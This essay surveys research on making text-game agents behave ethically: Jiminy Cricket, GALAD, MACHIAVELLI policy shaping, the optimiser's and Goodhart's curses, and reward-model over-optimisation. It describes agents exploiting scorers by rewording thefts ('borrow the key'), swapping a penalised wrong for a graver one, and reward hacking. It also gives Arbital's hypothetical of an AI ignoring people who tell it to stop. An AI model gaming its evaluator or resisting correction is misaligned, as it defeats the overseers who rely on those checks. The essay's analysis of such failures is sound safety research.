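Suppose an agent finds a lever that floods a cellar where someone is trapped. The scorer rates the text "I pull the lever" as harmless, so policy shaping never blocks the action. A reward penalty comes after the game has responded. If part of the training set-up labels the drowning as a harm, the agent loses half a point and its Q-value for pulling the lever falls. Q-learning can then lower the values of earlier steps, such as breaking the lock on the lever, if they serve no other purpose.

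Hendrycks and colleagues call this the fundamental advantage of reward shaping, but their experiment was unlikely to show it. The learned version of reward shaping used the same classifier and threshold as policy shaping, so it also depended on judgements that missed the consequences. Its immorality score was 2.15, between those of the plain agent and the thresholded one.

The oracle version had accurate information about harm, but its immorality was 1.26, nearly ten times the figure for the oracle with policy shaping. One reason is that the agent has to do wrong before it can learn not to. Policy shaping worked from the first step, and the thresholded agent behaved better than the plain one throughout training. This matters for any agent that learns in the real world, where harm done during training is real.

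Another reason is the size of the penalty. A wrong act that earns one point in the game is still worth half a point after reward shaping, so the agent still gains by doing it. Policy shaping subtracted 10 from the act's Q-value. The experiment therefore changed both the size of the penalty and where it was applied, so we cannot tell how much each contributed to the difference. Hendrycks and colleagues suggest combining the two methods, which would let the agent avoid obvious wrongs immediately and learn about the less obvious ones from their effects.

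### Agents that barely played

These agents all completed less than 4 percent of the games on average. Even when they started 80 percent of the way along the expert's route, the plain and thresholded agents won less than 5 percent of the remaining points. The agents solved few of the puzzles in which points and ethics might conflict, so the experiment provides limited evidence about an agent that maximises a composite score well.

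The expert walkthroughs avoid most unnecessary wrongs, but they still have an average immorality of 22.76 when played from the start of a game. The amount ranges from none in Deadline to a great deal in Zork II. In many of the games, a player apparently has to do things that the labels count as wrong to get the full score. An agent with a perfect veto could not finish such a game. The oracle agent's completion was only slightly below the plain agent's, 3.52 against 3.68, but both won too few points to have faced many of those choices.

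Immorality per percent completed is misleading for the same reason. The oracle agent scored 0.04, better than the human expert's 0.14, but it only had to behave well through the small part of the games it completed, while the expert finished them.

The agents were also poor at finding weaknesses in their scorer. They sampled commands from a short list written by a language model trained on people's ordinary play, instead of searching for the best wording. A stronger agent could look for phrasings that describe a theft but score below 0.39. The 39 percent reduction is good evidence that a rough scorer can make a weak agent less destructive, but it gives no reason to expect the same from a strong agent.

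### GALAD and the filtered list

Ammanabrolu and colleagues moved the ethical estimate to an earlier stage. Before their agent, GALAD, starts learning to win, it learns which commands not to propose. The estimate comes from Delphi, which rates each command together with the last two things the game displayed.

Delphi has 11 billion parameters, which makes it too slow to consult at every step. The agent also could not score every possible command, since a game like Zork I allows about 10¹⁴ of them at each turn. The researchers instead trained a version of GPT-2, about a hundredth of Delphi's size, on Delphi's judgements, a process known as distillation. This smaller model proposes the commands.

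To train it, they collected nearly 700,000 examples of a scene c and a command a that suits it, taken from records of other text games. An ordinary language model would train on the loss

L = −log P(a | c)

where P(a | c) is the probability that the model gives to the command in that scene. Reducing this loss makes the model more likely to propose what players did. GALAD scales each example by Delphi's opinion of it:

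L_GALAD = λ · (1 − P(bad | c, a)) · L

Here P(bad | c, a) is Delphi's probability that the command is bad, and λ is a constant that sets the overall strength. A command that Delphi rates 95 percent likely to be bad counts one-nineteenth as much as one it rates 5 percent likely to be bad, so the small model learns a version of human play in which harmful acts are rare.

If the model fits its training data well, a command's share of the proposals is roughly its share in the data multiplied by 1 − P(bad), rescaled so that the shares add up to one. Suppose that players steal the lamp in 6 percent of similar scenes and Delphi rates the theft 90 percent likely to be bad, while the other commands are harmless. Theft then makes up about 0.6 percent of the proposals. GALAD draws 40 candidates at each step. If the draws were independent, this weighting would reduce the chance that theft appears at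 least once from 92 percent to about 21 percent.

So the filter is a leaky one, and it leaks more as the agent considers more options. With 400 draws, the theft would be back on the list about 91 percent of the time. Nothing penalises it after that, because GALAD's Q-values reflect only the game's points. (GALAD's sampling method drops the least likely words, which would block some rare commands altogether.)

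The published results measure harm differently from the Jiminy Cricket paper. Their measure leaves out severity, which people had trouble agreeing on, and includes harm to the agent itself.

| Agent | Harm | Completion (%) | Harm per percent completed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain agent | 2.35 | 3.48 | 0.68 |
| Thresholded penalty | 1.48 | 3.39 | 0.44 |
| Thresholded penalty, more game data | 2.16 | 3.62 | 0.60 |
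| GALAD | 1.26 | 3.76 | 0.33 |
| GALAD with policy shaping | 1.33 | 3.54 | 0.38 |
| GALAD with reward shaping | 1.53 | 2.45 | 0.63 |
| GALAD with a perfect scorer | 0.45 | 3.52 | 0.13 |

Ammanabrolu and colleagues report that their agent, GALAD, achieves 4 percent better task performance and 25 percent less harm than the next best agents. Each figure compares GALAD with a different agent, and the 25 percent refers to harm per percent completed. Harm itself fell by 15 percent, from 1.48 to 1.26. Completion rose by 0.14 of a percentage point, which is small given that the standard deviation between runs was up to 0.1.

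Comparing GALAD with the thresholded agent trained on the same enlarged set of game records is more informative. The extra data made the thresholded agent better at playing but raised its harm by 46 percent, since the records contain plenty of bad behaviour. GALAD did 42 percent less harm than that agent and completed slightly more of the games. Some of the improvement may be due to Delphi, which is a stronger judge than the older scorer, but filtering the proposals clearly helped to offset the bias in the data.

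Adding a penalty on top of the filter worsened the results. With policy shaping, which used a smaller version of Delphi, harm was slightly higher and completion slightly lower than with the filter alone. With reward shaping, completion dropped by about a third. Ammanabrolu and colleagues argue that penalties make the agent pursue two conflicting aims while it is still learning, and that it is easier to decide beforehand what the agent should not do. The reward penalty in this test was proportional to the estimated wrongness, with a weight of 10, so it was probably far harsher than the half-point penalty in the earlier experiment, and a milder one might have done less damage.

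They also trained a reversed GALAD, whose small model learned to prefer the commands that Delphi disliked. It did more harm than GALAD, at 2.2, and completed less, at 3.49 percent. They conclude that good conduct need not reduce success and sometimes helps. This is plausible, since most actions that earn points in these games involve no wrong, but it may not hold for a player that finishes the games. In one published transcript, the fully trained agent tries to climb into a microwave oven, and GALAD completed less than 4 percent on average, even though some of its runs began late in a game.

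Points and ethics still conflict when a filter is used. If a harmful command is the only way forward, removing it puts ethics ahead of points, and the agent will never learn how many points it gave up. A designer may want exactly that for murder, but it is less attractive for trespassing to rescue a kidnapped child.

### Language models as players

General-purpose language models have since overtaken these agents. They read the game's text, reason about it and type a command, without Q-values or training on the particular game. *TextQuests* (Phan, Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tested them on the same 25 Infocom games and reused the Jiminy Cricket labels to measure harm.

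GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model at the time, made 37.8 percent progress without help and 71.2 percent when it could read the games' official hint booklets. With the hints, it finished five of the games. These figures are not directly comparable with the earlier completion scores because Phan and colleagues measured progress by story checkpoints instead of points, allowed 500 steps instead of 100, and let the models return to any earlier position. Even so, both results are far above those of the earlier agents, which stalled below 4 percent.

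These models had no separate ethics scorer to guide them and were told only to finish the game. The harm they did therefore reflects whatever restraint they had learned in general training, and it varied a good deal. With the hints, OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4 made almost the same progress (60.4 and 61.4 percent), but their harm scores were 17.2 and 31.4. More progress did not necessarily mean more harm, even for players that got much further than CALM or GALAD.

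Longer play brought more harm. When the researchers extended the unaided runs from 500 to 800 steps, GPT-5's progress rose only from 37.8 to 41.2 percent, while its harm score rose from 17.2 to 26.2. Hendrycks and colleagues had seen the same pattern in their much weaker agents, which won most of their points early in an episode but kept doing harm at a steady rate. A stuck agent keeps trying things, some of them harmful. Limiting how long it may continue without progress would prevent some of this harm without requiring any moral judgement.

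The games are now also used to test models that were not built to play them. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* lists the TextQuests harm score among the six tests in its risk ranking of leading models.

Designers can ask a language model to behave ethically in such games. One prompt that Mujtaba and colleagues used in the MACHIAVELLI games tells the model to play as a good and moral person. They also kept the separate scorer, but applied it to agents that were already trained, which lets a designer change the weight on ethics without retraining the agent.

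## Changing the weight on ethics, and trading one wrong for another

An agent trained with a given weight on ethics must be retrained whenever that weight changes, and training took Mujtaba and colleagues several hours for each agent and game. Their method, test-time policy shaping, instead changes a trained agent's choices while it plays.

### Mixing two sets of probabilities

The game agent in this method has learned only to collect points. A Boltzmann policy turns its Q-values into probabilities. The same formula, applied to the ethics classifiers' outputs with the sign reversed, gives the highest probability to the action that looks least wrong. The agent then acts on a mixture of the two:

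π(a) = (1 − α) · P_game(a) + α · P_ethics(a)

The agent chooses actions based only on points at α = 0, and only on the classifiers' estimates at α = 1. The table below applies the formula to the key example, with task values of 8, 5 and 0 and wrongness estimates of 0.7, 0.1 and 0.02.

| Action | α = 0 | α = 0.2 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.8 | α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the key | 95.2% | 76.3% | 48.0% | 19.6% | 0.7% |
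| Ask for the key | 4.7% | 6.9% | 10.1% | 13.3% | 15.4% |
| Wait | 0.03% | 16.8% | 41.9% | 67.1% | 83.9% |

The agent draws its action at random from these probabilities instead of always taking the most probable action (argmax). This is like tossing a weighted coin before every move to decide whether the action comes from the points-seeking policy or the classifiers. With argmax on the same probabilities, the agent would always steal up to an α of about 0.53 and always wait above that.

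Asking for the key is never the most likely action, although the subtraction rule chose it at every weight between 5 and 62.5. It ranks second on both choosers' lists, and a coin toss between the choosers gives little probability to a compromise that ranks first on neither list.

The mixture limits how much a large reward can influence the agent. If stealing were worth 80 points, an agent that subtracted a penalty with w = 10 would always steal, but a mixture at α = 0.8 would steal only about one time in five. Unfortunately, the mixture would also kill someone about one time in five if the points-seeking policy selected killing, however confidently the classifiers label killing as wrong.

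### Results on the MACHIAVELLI games

Mujtaba and colleagues tested the method on the MACHIAVELLI games, which Pan and colleagues released in 2023. The games contain more than 572,000 scenes and work like choose-your-own-adventure books, with the agent picking from a short list of options. *Can Artificial Intelligence Embody Moral Values?* (Swoboda and Lauwaert, 2024) describes a scene in which an armed villain turns away from the player to face a newcomer. The player can shoot him, grab his rifle or kick his legs from under him. Eliminating the villain is one of the game's achievements, so an agent trained on achievements has a reason to shoot.

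From the benchmark's 30 test games, Mujtaba and colleagues chose ten that cover a wide range of wrongs. They trained a separate agent on each game for 50,000 steps and had it play that game ten times. The classifiers had learned from other games. In the results below, points are a percentage of those available. Violations and power-seeking are totals over a playthrough, scaled so that an agent choosing actions at random scores 100.

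| Agent | Points | Violations | Power-seeking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Points only | 29.67 | 162.05 | 163.67 |
| Trained with an artificial conscience | 27.65 | 105.70 | 106.31 |
| Mixture, α = 0.2 | 19.2 | 106.0 | 103.1 |
| Mixture, α = 0.5 | 15.6 | 100.1 | 96.4 |
| Mixture, α = 0.8 | 13.0 | 96.4 | 89.9 |
| Mixture, α = 1.0 | 11.9 | 94.7 | 87.9 |
| Language model prompted to be good | 12.39 | 96.98 | 99.35 |
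| Random | 11.98 | 100 | 100 |
| Perfect scorer | 13.1 | 82.3 | 89.4 |

The agent with an artificial conscience had a thresholded penalty in place while it learned to play. The language model is Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a small model from 2023, so its scores are weak evidence about the systems of 2026. The perfect scorer uses the benchmark's own labels.

Mujtaba and colleagues conclude that their mixture behaves more ethically than both the language models and the conscience-trained agent. On total violations this holds at α = 0.8 and above, though the margin over the prompted language model is small. But a designer who wanted an agent that both scores well and behaves ethically would pick the conscience-trained one. At α = 0.5, the mixture's total violations are 5.6 lower than that agent's, but its score is 12 points (44 percent) lower. At α = 0.2, its violations are about the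 same and it still scores 8 points less. With the classifiers in full control, it scores no more than random play.

The total is a harsh measure of the method, however, because each run steered the agent away from only one kind of wrong and left it free to commit all the others. The 94.7 is an average over these runs. Even the perfect scorer, which also targeted one kind of wrong at a time, only reduced the total to 82.3.

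The method looks much better on the wrong it targets. At α = 1, the agent steered away from killing scored 50.4 for killing, compared with 102.3 for the conscience-trained agent. The corresponding scores were 64.6 and 98.4 for deception, and 47.1 and 113.8 for intending harm. So a designer who cares about one wrong, and is willing to lose most of the points, can reduce that wrong more with the mixture than with the artificial conscience.

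The perfect scorer reduced killing further, to 30.4. Better classifiers would probably close only part of that gap. *Just Ask Jev* (Guo, Deng and colleagues, 2026) used MACHIAVELLI to test a model that detects misbehaviour, and found that the benchmark's labels depend on annotated consequences that the scene and its options do not reveal.

The ten games also differ widely. The points-only agent's killing score averaged 162 across them, with a standard deviation of 190. The mixture's improvements were statistically significant for most attributes, but not for stealing, spying or trespassing.

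### Steering in the opposite direction

Mujtaba and colleagues also ran the method with the sign reversed, so that it favoured the wrong each classifier was trained to detect. They wanted to show that a designer can undo earlier training. Readers can also use the results to check how much of the drop in violations was due to ethics.

| Measure | Points only | Away from wrong, α = 0.2 | Towards wrong, α = 0.2 | Away from wrong, α = 0.8 | Towards wrong, α = 0.8 |
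|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Points | 29.7 | 19.2 | 19.3 | 13.0 | 14.4 |
| All violations | 162.1 | 106.0 | 107.8 | 96.4 | 109.8 |
| Killing | 162.2 | 104.0 | 117.0 | 74.1 | 144.4 |
| Deception | 141.8 | 92.5 | 111.5 | 70.6 | 158.8 |

At α = 0.2, steering the agent away from wrongs cut total violations by 56, and steering it towards them cut the total by 54. An agent steered to kill more killed less than an unsteered one. Nearly all of the reduction at this setting therefore does not come from what the classifiers have learned about ethics.

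The likely explanation is that any interference spoils the agent's plans. Its Q-values are accurate only if it keeps following its own policy. At α = 0.2, the classifiers take over about one choice in five, so the agent has only about a 1 percent chance of following its own policy for 20 choices in a row. It drifts towards something like random play, which earns few points and, on this scale, commits fewer wrongs than skilled play. The conscience-trained agent learned with the penalty in place, so it could find plans that worked around it, which would explain why it kept nearly all its points.

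The gap between the two directions is a fairer measure of the classifiers' contribution. At α = 0.2, the gap is 2 for total violations, 13 for killing and 19 for deception. At α = 0.8, it is 13, 70 and 88 respectively. The classifiers therefore give much more control over the wrong they target than over total violations.

That control works in both directions on the conscience-trained agent too. Steering it towards killing at α = 0.8 raised its killing score from 102.3 to 163.0, the same level as the points-only agent. Mujtaba and colleagues count this as an advantage, since a designer may want to remove values that turn out to be mistaken. But whoever controls the classifiers during play can also cancel the ethical training. Steering the agent towards ethical behaviour at α = 0.2 reduced total violations only slightly, from 105.7 to 104.0, while points fell from 27.7 to 18.3.

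The weight on ethics can change as the agent acts, instead of staying at a fixed α. Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, subtract a penalty whose weight rises after a violation and falls after a move without one. In one MACHIAVELLI game, this cut the violation rate from 21.5 to 12.7 percent without reducing the reward, though stricter targets did reduce the reward.

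### A milder wrong in place of a graver one

Mujtaba and colleagues next asked what happens to other wrongs when an agent is steered away from one. They computed rank correlations between attributes across the steered agents. A positive correlation means that agents that did more of one wrong tended to do more of the other, and a negative one means they tended to do less of it.

Killing, physical harm, non-physical harm, stealing and power-seeking rose and fell together, partly because annotators had to mark every killing as physical harm as well. Deception and spying moved in the opposite direction, with agents that killed and injured less tending to lie and spy more.

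Mujtaba and colleagues attribute this to how the games are written. A scene often gives the player several ways past an obstacle, and the alternative to killing a guard may be lying to him. An agent steered away from killing the guard lies to him instead. Most people would call that an improvement, but a simple count of violations would stay the same.

Earlier results on the benchmark fit this account but do not establish it. Swoboda and Lauwaert report that in the original 2023 experiments the conscience-trained agent improved on ten kinds of wrong and got worse on deception, betrayal and trespassing. GPT-4, prompted to behave well, improved on everything except deception, where it was slightly worse. They suggest two other reasons for the conscience-trained agent's result. The scorer's training data may not clearly mark white lies as wrong, and betrayal may sometimes have been the better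 option. In the ten games that Mujtaba and colleagues used, the same kind of agent lied less than the points-only agent, so the method does not always increase deception.

The agent can also trade a milder wrong for a graver one. Suppose it can get past a guard by lying, which has a task value of 8, or by killing him, which has a task value of 7, or it can turn back, which has a task value of 0. Without an ethics scorer, it lies. Now the designer adds a scorer for deception alone, with a weight of 10, and the scorer returns 0.9 for the lie and 0.02 for the other two options. Lying scores 8 − 9 = −1, killing scores 7 − 0.2 = 6.8, and turning back scores −0.2. The agent now kills the guard, even though the scorer rated deception accurately and the penalty did reduce lying.

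Adding a scorer for killing, also with a weight of 10, stops this. If it returns 0.95 for killing the guard and 0.02 for the other options, killing scores −2.7, the lie −1.2 and turning back −0.4, so the agent turns back. A designer who thinks a lie is acceptable here has to weight the two wrongs differently. With a weight of 5 on deception and 50 on killing, the lie has the highest score, 2.5. The designer therefore has to include both wrongs and decide how much worse one is than the other.

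### Counting several wrongs at once

Test-time policy shaping handles multiple wrongs worse than subtraction does, because it averages the classifiers' probabilities. In the guard scene, the killing classifier splits nearly all its probability equally between lying and turning back, since neither involves killing. The deception classifier does the same with killing and turning back. The average is about 50 percent for turning back, 25 percent for lying and 25 percent for killing. So even at α = 1, with both wrongs counted and both classifiers correct, the agent kills the guard about a quarter of the time.

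Averaging also gives each classifier less influence as the designer adds more. With ten classifiers and α = 0.5, each one controls 5 percent of the agent's choices. Mujtaba and colleagues weighted all targets equally and suggest unequal weights for future work. When they steered agents away from two wrongs at once at α = 0.5, the average total was 96.8, compared with 100.1 for one wrong at a time. This gain is small relative to the standard deviation of the agents' totals, which was about 13.

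If wrongs generally moved together, reducing one would reduce the rest, and less averaging would be needed. Evidence from outside the games suggests that the link is weak. Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models*, compared OpenAI models on many tests of deception, reward hacking and other misconduct. The average rank correlation between two tests was 0.107, which is above chance, but a designer could infer very little about one test from the result of another.

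Yet the same researchers found that training can improve many kinds of conduct together. They rewarded a model for fifteen traits, including honesty, fairness and caution, in realistic conversations that made up 5 percent of its training data. The model did better than one with the same amount of ordinary training on 44 of 53 separate tests, including MACHIAVELLI, and significantly worse on three. Because they rewarded many traits at once, the result does not show what penalising a single wrong would do.

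### Why testing the scorer does not reveal the exchange

Penalising one flaw in a language model has also made other flaws worse. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small model with a reward that favoured good answers and subtracted a penalty for length. The average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (words or parts of words), as intended. But the model also expressed more confidence in its answers, while its accuracy on open-ended factual questions dropped from 56 to 41 percent. The same training without the length penalty left confidence and accuracy unchanged.

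They also prove that no score computed on a fixed set of test answers can distinguish a successful correction from one that swaps one flaw for another, even if the tester knows the true quality of every answer. In the proof, they keep the test answers, the reward and the correction the same, and vary only the model that training starts from. The test scores are therefore identical, but training improves one model and replaces the other's old flaw with a new one.

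The theorem is about flaws in the rewards used to train language models, but the same problem arises in the guard scene. A deception classifier's accuracy on labelled sentences is the same whether the agent's alternative to lying is turning back or killing someone. To find out which the agent will do, a designer has to let it play with the penalty on and count the wrongs that the penalty doesn't cover. For language models, Lamparth and colleagues similarly recommend training against the corrected reward and then measuring the flaws that the correction did not target. They surveyed 30 published corrections and found none with enough reported to rule out that it had traded one flaw for another. With MACHIAVELLI, a designer can count the kinds of wrong that its annotators labelled.

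## Why the highest score is often a mistaken one

An agent that picks the option with the highest score tends to pick one whose score is too high. This happens even if the scorer is right on average, because overestimating an option's score makes the agent more likely to pick it.

### The best of 100 options

Suppose each option has a true value V, and the agent sees only a score S = V + E, where E is an error unrelated to V. Let V and E both follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Their variances add up, so the scores have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41. The largest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages 2.51, so the best of 100 scores averages 2.51 × √2, or about 3.55.

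Value and error have the same distribution and count equally towards the score, so on average each supplies half of it. The winner's true value averages 1.77, and the other 1.77 is error. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, prove the general rule for normal distributions. With both means at zero, it is

E[V | S = s] = s · Var(V) / (Var(V) + Var(E))

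If the errors had a standard deviation of 3 instead of 1, an option's true value would average only a tenth of its score. The highest-scoring of 100 options would have an average score of 7.93 and an average true value of 0.79.

| Options compared | Winner's expected score | Winner's expected true value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 |
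| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 |

In this example, the agent still finds better options as it compares more of them, but it also overrates its choice by a growing amount.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) described this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse* for people who rank projects by estimated value. They showed that the chosen project will on average be worth less than its estimate, even if every estimate is unbiased. Their simplest case, which the Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Optimizer's curse* quotes, has three options that are all worth zero. If the estimates have a standard deviation of 1, the highest estimate averages 0.85, so the decision maker overestimates the chosen option by 0.85 on average.

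The disappointment is smaller when one option is better than the others. With a separation of 1 between the true values, the disappointment averages 0.54 and the best option is chosen 73 percent of the time. With a separation of 3, it averages 0.07. Smith and Winkler corrected the first average from 0.22 to 0.54 in 2007, after a reader found a mistake in the original paper's simulation.

Their Bayesian remedy is for the decision maker to shrink each estimate towards what similar options are usually worth, and to shrink the noisy ones most. In the best-of-100 example, this means halving every score. This keeps the scores in the same order, so the agent still picks the same option, but it no longer expects too much from it.

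Discounting estimates for noise can change which action an agent picks if some estimates are noisier than others. Arbital gives an example with ten actions. Five are worth $10 each, with estimates that are typically off by $2, and five are worth −$20 each, with estimates that are typically off by $100. An agent that picks the action with the highest estimate will choose one of the bad actions about 90 percent of the time. If it knew how noisy each estimate was, it would heavily discount high estimates for the bad actions.

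An ethics scorer's errors are probably also larger on wordings unlike its training sentences. A designer could shrink the estimates for those wordings more, but would first need to estimate how unreliable the scorer is on each wording. As Arbital points out, a wide search will also find the places where that estimate of unreliability is wrong.

### "Borrow the key"

The disguised theft in the key example was "borrow the key while the owner sleeps". Suppose the agent can also use the shorter command "borrow the key", which describes the same theft but gives the scorer even less information. The scorer returns 0.15, when the correct score is 0.7.

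| Action | Task value | Wrongness | Score at w = 6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steal the key | 8 | 0.7 | 3.8 |
| Ask for the key | 5 | 0.1 | 4.4 |
| Wait | 0 | 0.02 | −0.12 |
| "Borrow the key" | 8 | 0.15 | 7.1 |

With only the first three actions, the agent asks. With the fourth, it takes the key without permission.

Changing the weight w hardly helps. Before, the agent asked at any weight between 5 and 62.5. Now "borrowing" scores higher than asking until w reaches 60, where 8 − 0.15w = 5 − 0.1w, so the agent asks only between 60 and 62.5, a range that a designer would be very lucky to hit.

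The danger grows with the number of wordings the agent can try, even if the scorer's error rate stays the same. At w = 6, any description of the theft with an estimate below 0.6 scores higher than asking. Suppose the scorer mistakenly gives one wording in twenty an estimate that low, and its mistakes are independent. An agent that can try only one wording steals 5 percent of the time. With 20 wordings it steals 64 percent of the time, and with 100, more than 99 percent.

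### Goodhart's curse

Smith and Winkler's decision maker has the right goal but estimates it badly. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky extended the argument to agents whose goal is itself slightly wrong, and called the result Goodhart's curse. An agent that strongly optimises a proxy U instead of people's true values V will tend to end up where U is higher than V. This can happen without any ill will, because unusually high values of U often occur where U is mistaken.

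More evidence fixes only part of this problem. Arbital distinguishes the true values V, the formal target T that the designers wrote down, and the agent's current estimate of T. As the agent learns, its estimate approaches T, but T gets no closer to V. For an ethics scorer, T might be the label that most crowdworkers would give a sentence. A scorer that predicted those labels perfectly would still approve "borrow the key" if the crowdworkers, who can't see the scene, took it for an innocent request.

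Designers can make the agent unsure about morality so that it avoids anything that might be bad, but this protects people only while the agent stays unsure. In Arbital's example, designers define human values by reference to human brains. At first the AI knows little about brains, so it listens when people say that killing a cat is wrong. Later it scans a brain and works out that, under the definition as written, it should give people heroin. It is no longer unsure, so it ignores people who tell it to stop.

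The entry says that nobody has convincingly set out the exact conditions for Goodhart's curse. It credits the researcher Scott Garrabrant with a case in which the curse does little damage. If a proxy and a target are positively correlated and jointly normal, the option with the highest proxy value is still the one most likely to have a high target value. The best-of-100 example is such a case. So errors in the score are enough to make an agent overrate its choice, but a wider search makes the choice itself worse only if the errors have some further property.

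### Light and heavy tails

One such property is how often very large errors occur. A distribution is light-tailed if extreme values become rare at least exponentially fast, as in the normal distribution. It is heavy-tailed if they become rare more slowly, as with large gains and losses on the stock market.

Suppose an option scores 10, the sum of its true value and an error. If both are standard normal, each most likely contributed 5, because a 10 from either alone would be far rarer than two 5s, so a very high score is good evidence of high value. If the errors are heavy-tailed instead, a single huge error is more likely than two fairly large contributions, and the score provides almost no information about value.

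*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves theorems about an agent that accepts only options scoring above a threshold. If the errors in the score are independent of true value and their tails fall off fast enough, the expected true value of the accepted options rises without limit as the threshold rises, provided that true value itself has no upper limit. If the errors are heavy-tailed and true value has much lighter tails, the expected true value falls back to that of an option picked at random, which the paper calls catastrophic Goodhart.

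A small change to the best-of-100 example shows how the fall begins. Suppose that one option in a thousand gets a score that is 20 points too high, and that the other errors stay normal. The winner's expected true value is 1.08 with 10 options and 1.61 with 100. With 1,000 options it drops to 0.97, because the list now usually contains at least one of these faulty scores, and a faulty score always wins. (With 10,000 options it recovers slightly, to about 1.07, because the agent can choose among several faulty options. Under a truly heavy tail, still larger errors would keep appearing.)

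Developers of language models often guard against such errors by penalising a model for drifting from its original behaviour. They measure the drift by the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL, between the new probabilities P and the old ones Q:

KL(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x) / Q(x) )

KL is zero if the two sets of probabilities are the same. Picking the best of n answers gives a KL of at most log n − (n − 1)/n, which is about 3.6 for n = 100.

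Kwa and colleagues prove that penalising KL divergence from the original model can fail completely if the scores are heavy-tailed. Suppose the original model gives an answer scoring over 10,000 once in a hundred million tries. A new model that does so once in a thousand tries has an average score about 10 points higher, yet its KL from the original is only about 0.01. If the original model's scores were normal with a standard deviation of 1, a new model that scored over 10,000 once in a thousand tries would have a KL of about 50,000. The theorem shows that such a model exists in the heavy-tailed case, but training may not find it.

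The researchers examined two openly available reward models, which are trained to score a language model's answers, to see which case applies in practice. The scores looked roughly normally distributed in most tests, and one test was ambiguous. They also searched for text strings with very high scores. The highest-scoring string they found scored 2.24, against an average of 0.33, but the original model was extremely unlikely to write it. Using it for 1 percent of answers would have given a KL divergence of 13 and raised the average score by only about 0.02.

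An ethics scorer that returns a probability cannot have heavy-tailed errors, because its estimate stays between 0 and 1. If the ethics weight w is 10, the worst possible error, rating a murder as perfectly innocent, raises the composite score by 10 points. Task values usually have no such limit, so a wildly overestimated Q-value can dominate the composite score.

### Errors that depend on the option

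Light tails are not enough if the size of the error depends on the option's value. Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample in which the scorer is exactly right about very good and very bad options. It is noisy, with an error whose standard deviation is 2, only for middling options with true values between −1 and 1. Almost every very high score then belongs to a middling option with a lucky error. As the threshold rises, the expected true value approaches 1 and goes no further. (The paper gives this limit as 0, but it should be 1, because options at the top of the middling range need the least luck.)

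Ethics scorers may well be less reliable for some acts than for others. The training data for the Jiminy Cricket scorer left out cases on which people disagreed, so its estimates are probably least reliable for acts that are neither clearly fine nor clearly wrong.

A proxy can also mislead without any random error. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) explains this geometrically. It describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. The policy's expected return is the sum of these frequencies, weighted by the rewards. The frequencies an agent can achieve form a solid with flat faces, and the proxy and the target each rise fastest in a particular direction.

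Suppose an agent has 12 turns, all idle at first, and can use each one for a chore or a theft. A chore is worth 3 to the designer and 4 on the proxy, while a theft is worth −1 to the designer and 5 on the proxy. The direction in which the proxy rises fastest adds two thefts for every chore, so every three idle turns replaced this way gain the designer 3 − 2 = 1. When the idle turns run out, the agent is doing 4 chores and 8 thefts, worth 4 to the designer and 56 on the proxy.

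At that point the agent has reached a face of the solid and has to change direction. It can raise the proxy only by replacing chores with thefts, and each swap adds 1 point to the proxy but lowers the designer's value by 4. The agent gains its last 4 proxy points this way, which lowers the designer's value by 16, and ends with 12 thefts, worth 60 on the proxy and −12 to the designer.

The proxy helped at first because its direction and the target's were less than 90 degrees apart. The smaller this angle, the less likely further optimisation is to reverse the gain. Karwowski and colleagues ran 30,400 trials in small simulated environments, such as grids and branching paths, with randomly generated rewards. In 19.3 percent of trials, the true reward rose and then fell as the agent optimised the proxy harder. Reversals therefore don't require a contrived example, but the percentage depends on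 how the researchers generated the rewards and can't be applied to other agents.

### Over-optimisation curves

Gao and colleagues, then at OpenAI, measured the same rise and fall in language models in 2022. Human judgements would have been too expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and called its scores the gold reward. The model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they used most of these to train smaller reward models as proxies. They then optimised language models against the proxies and checked the results against the gold reward.

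They used two methods. In best-of-n sampling, the model writes n answers and the proxy picks one. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself. With d for the square root of the KL from the original model, these formulas fitted the gold reward R:

best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

The constant α sets how fast the gold reward rises at first, and β sets how soon it starts to fall. For best-of-n sampling, the reward peaks at d = α/(2β). If α were 1 and β were 0.2, the peak would be at d = 2.5, which corresponds to picking the best of about 1,400 answers. Searching through more answers than that would make the chosen answer worse. The researchers found the best-of-n formula using n up to 1,000, and it correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

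Larger proxies had a smaller β, so their scores stayed more accurate under optimisation. More training data also helped, although with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons the proxies did little better than chance. The size of the language model mattered little. A model with 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL as one with 1.2 billion, and the gap between its proxy and gold scores was about the same. This is some evidence against the idea that a more capable agent always exploits its scorer more. But Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes, and they warn that their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy deliberately.

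Their rule for normal errors cannot explain the downturn, because under that rule the true value keeps rising with the score. They attribute most of the downturn to answers unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, a proxy may learn that longer answers are better and keep scoring them higher after extra length has stopped helping. Kwa and colleagues found light tails in the reward models they tested, and they similarly think the downturn comes from errors that depend on the answer's true value.

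*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits training methods that have no separate reward model. A quadratic in d fitted about as well, so the exact formula may matter less than the curve's overall shape.

### What the 2026 theory explains

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, show that the early rise is what one would expect from choosing among random draws. They assume that the true rewards of possible answers follow a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. If K is the largest KL that the designer allows, then for any positive number t

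average gain ≤ K/t + tσ²/2

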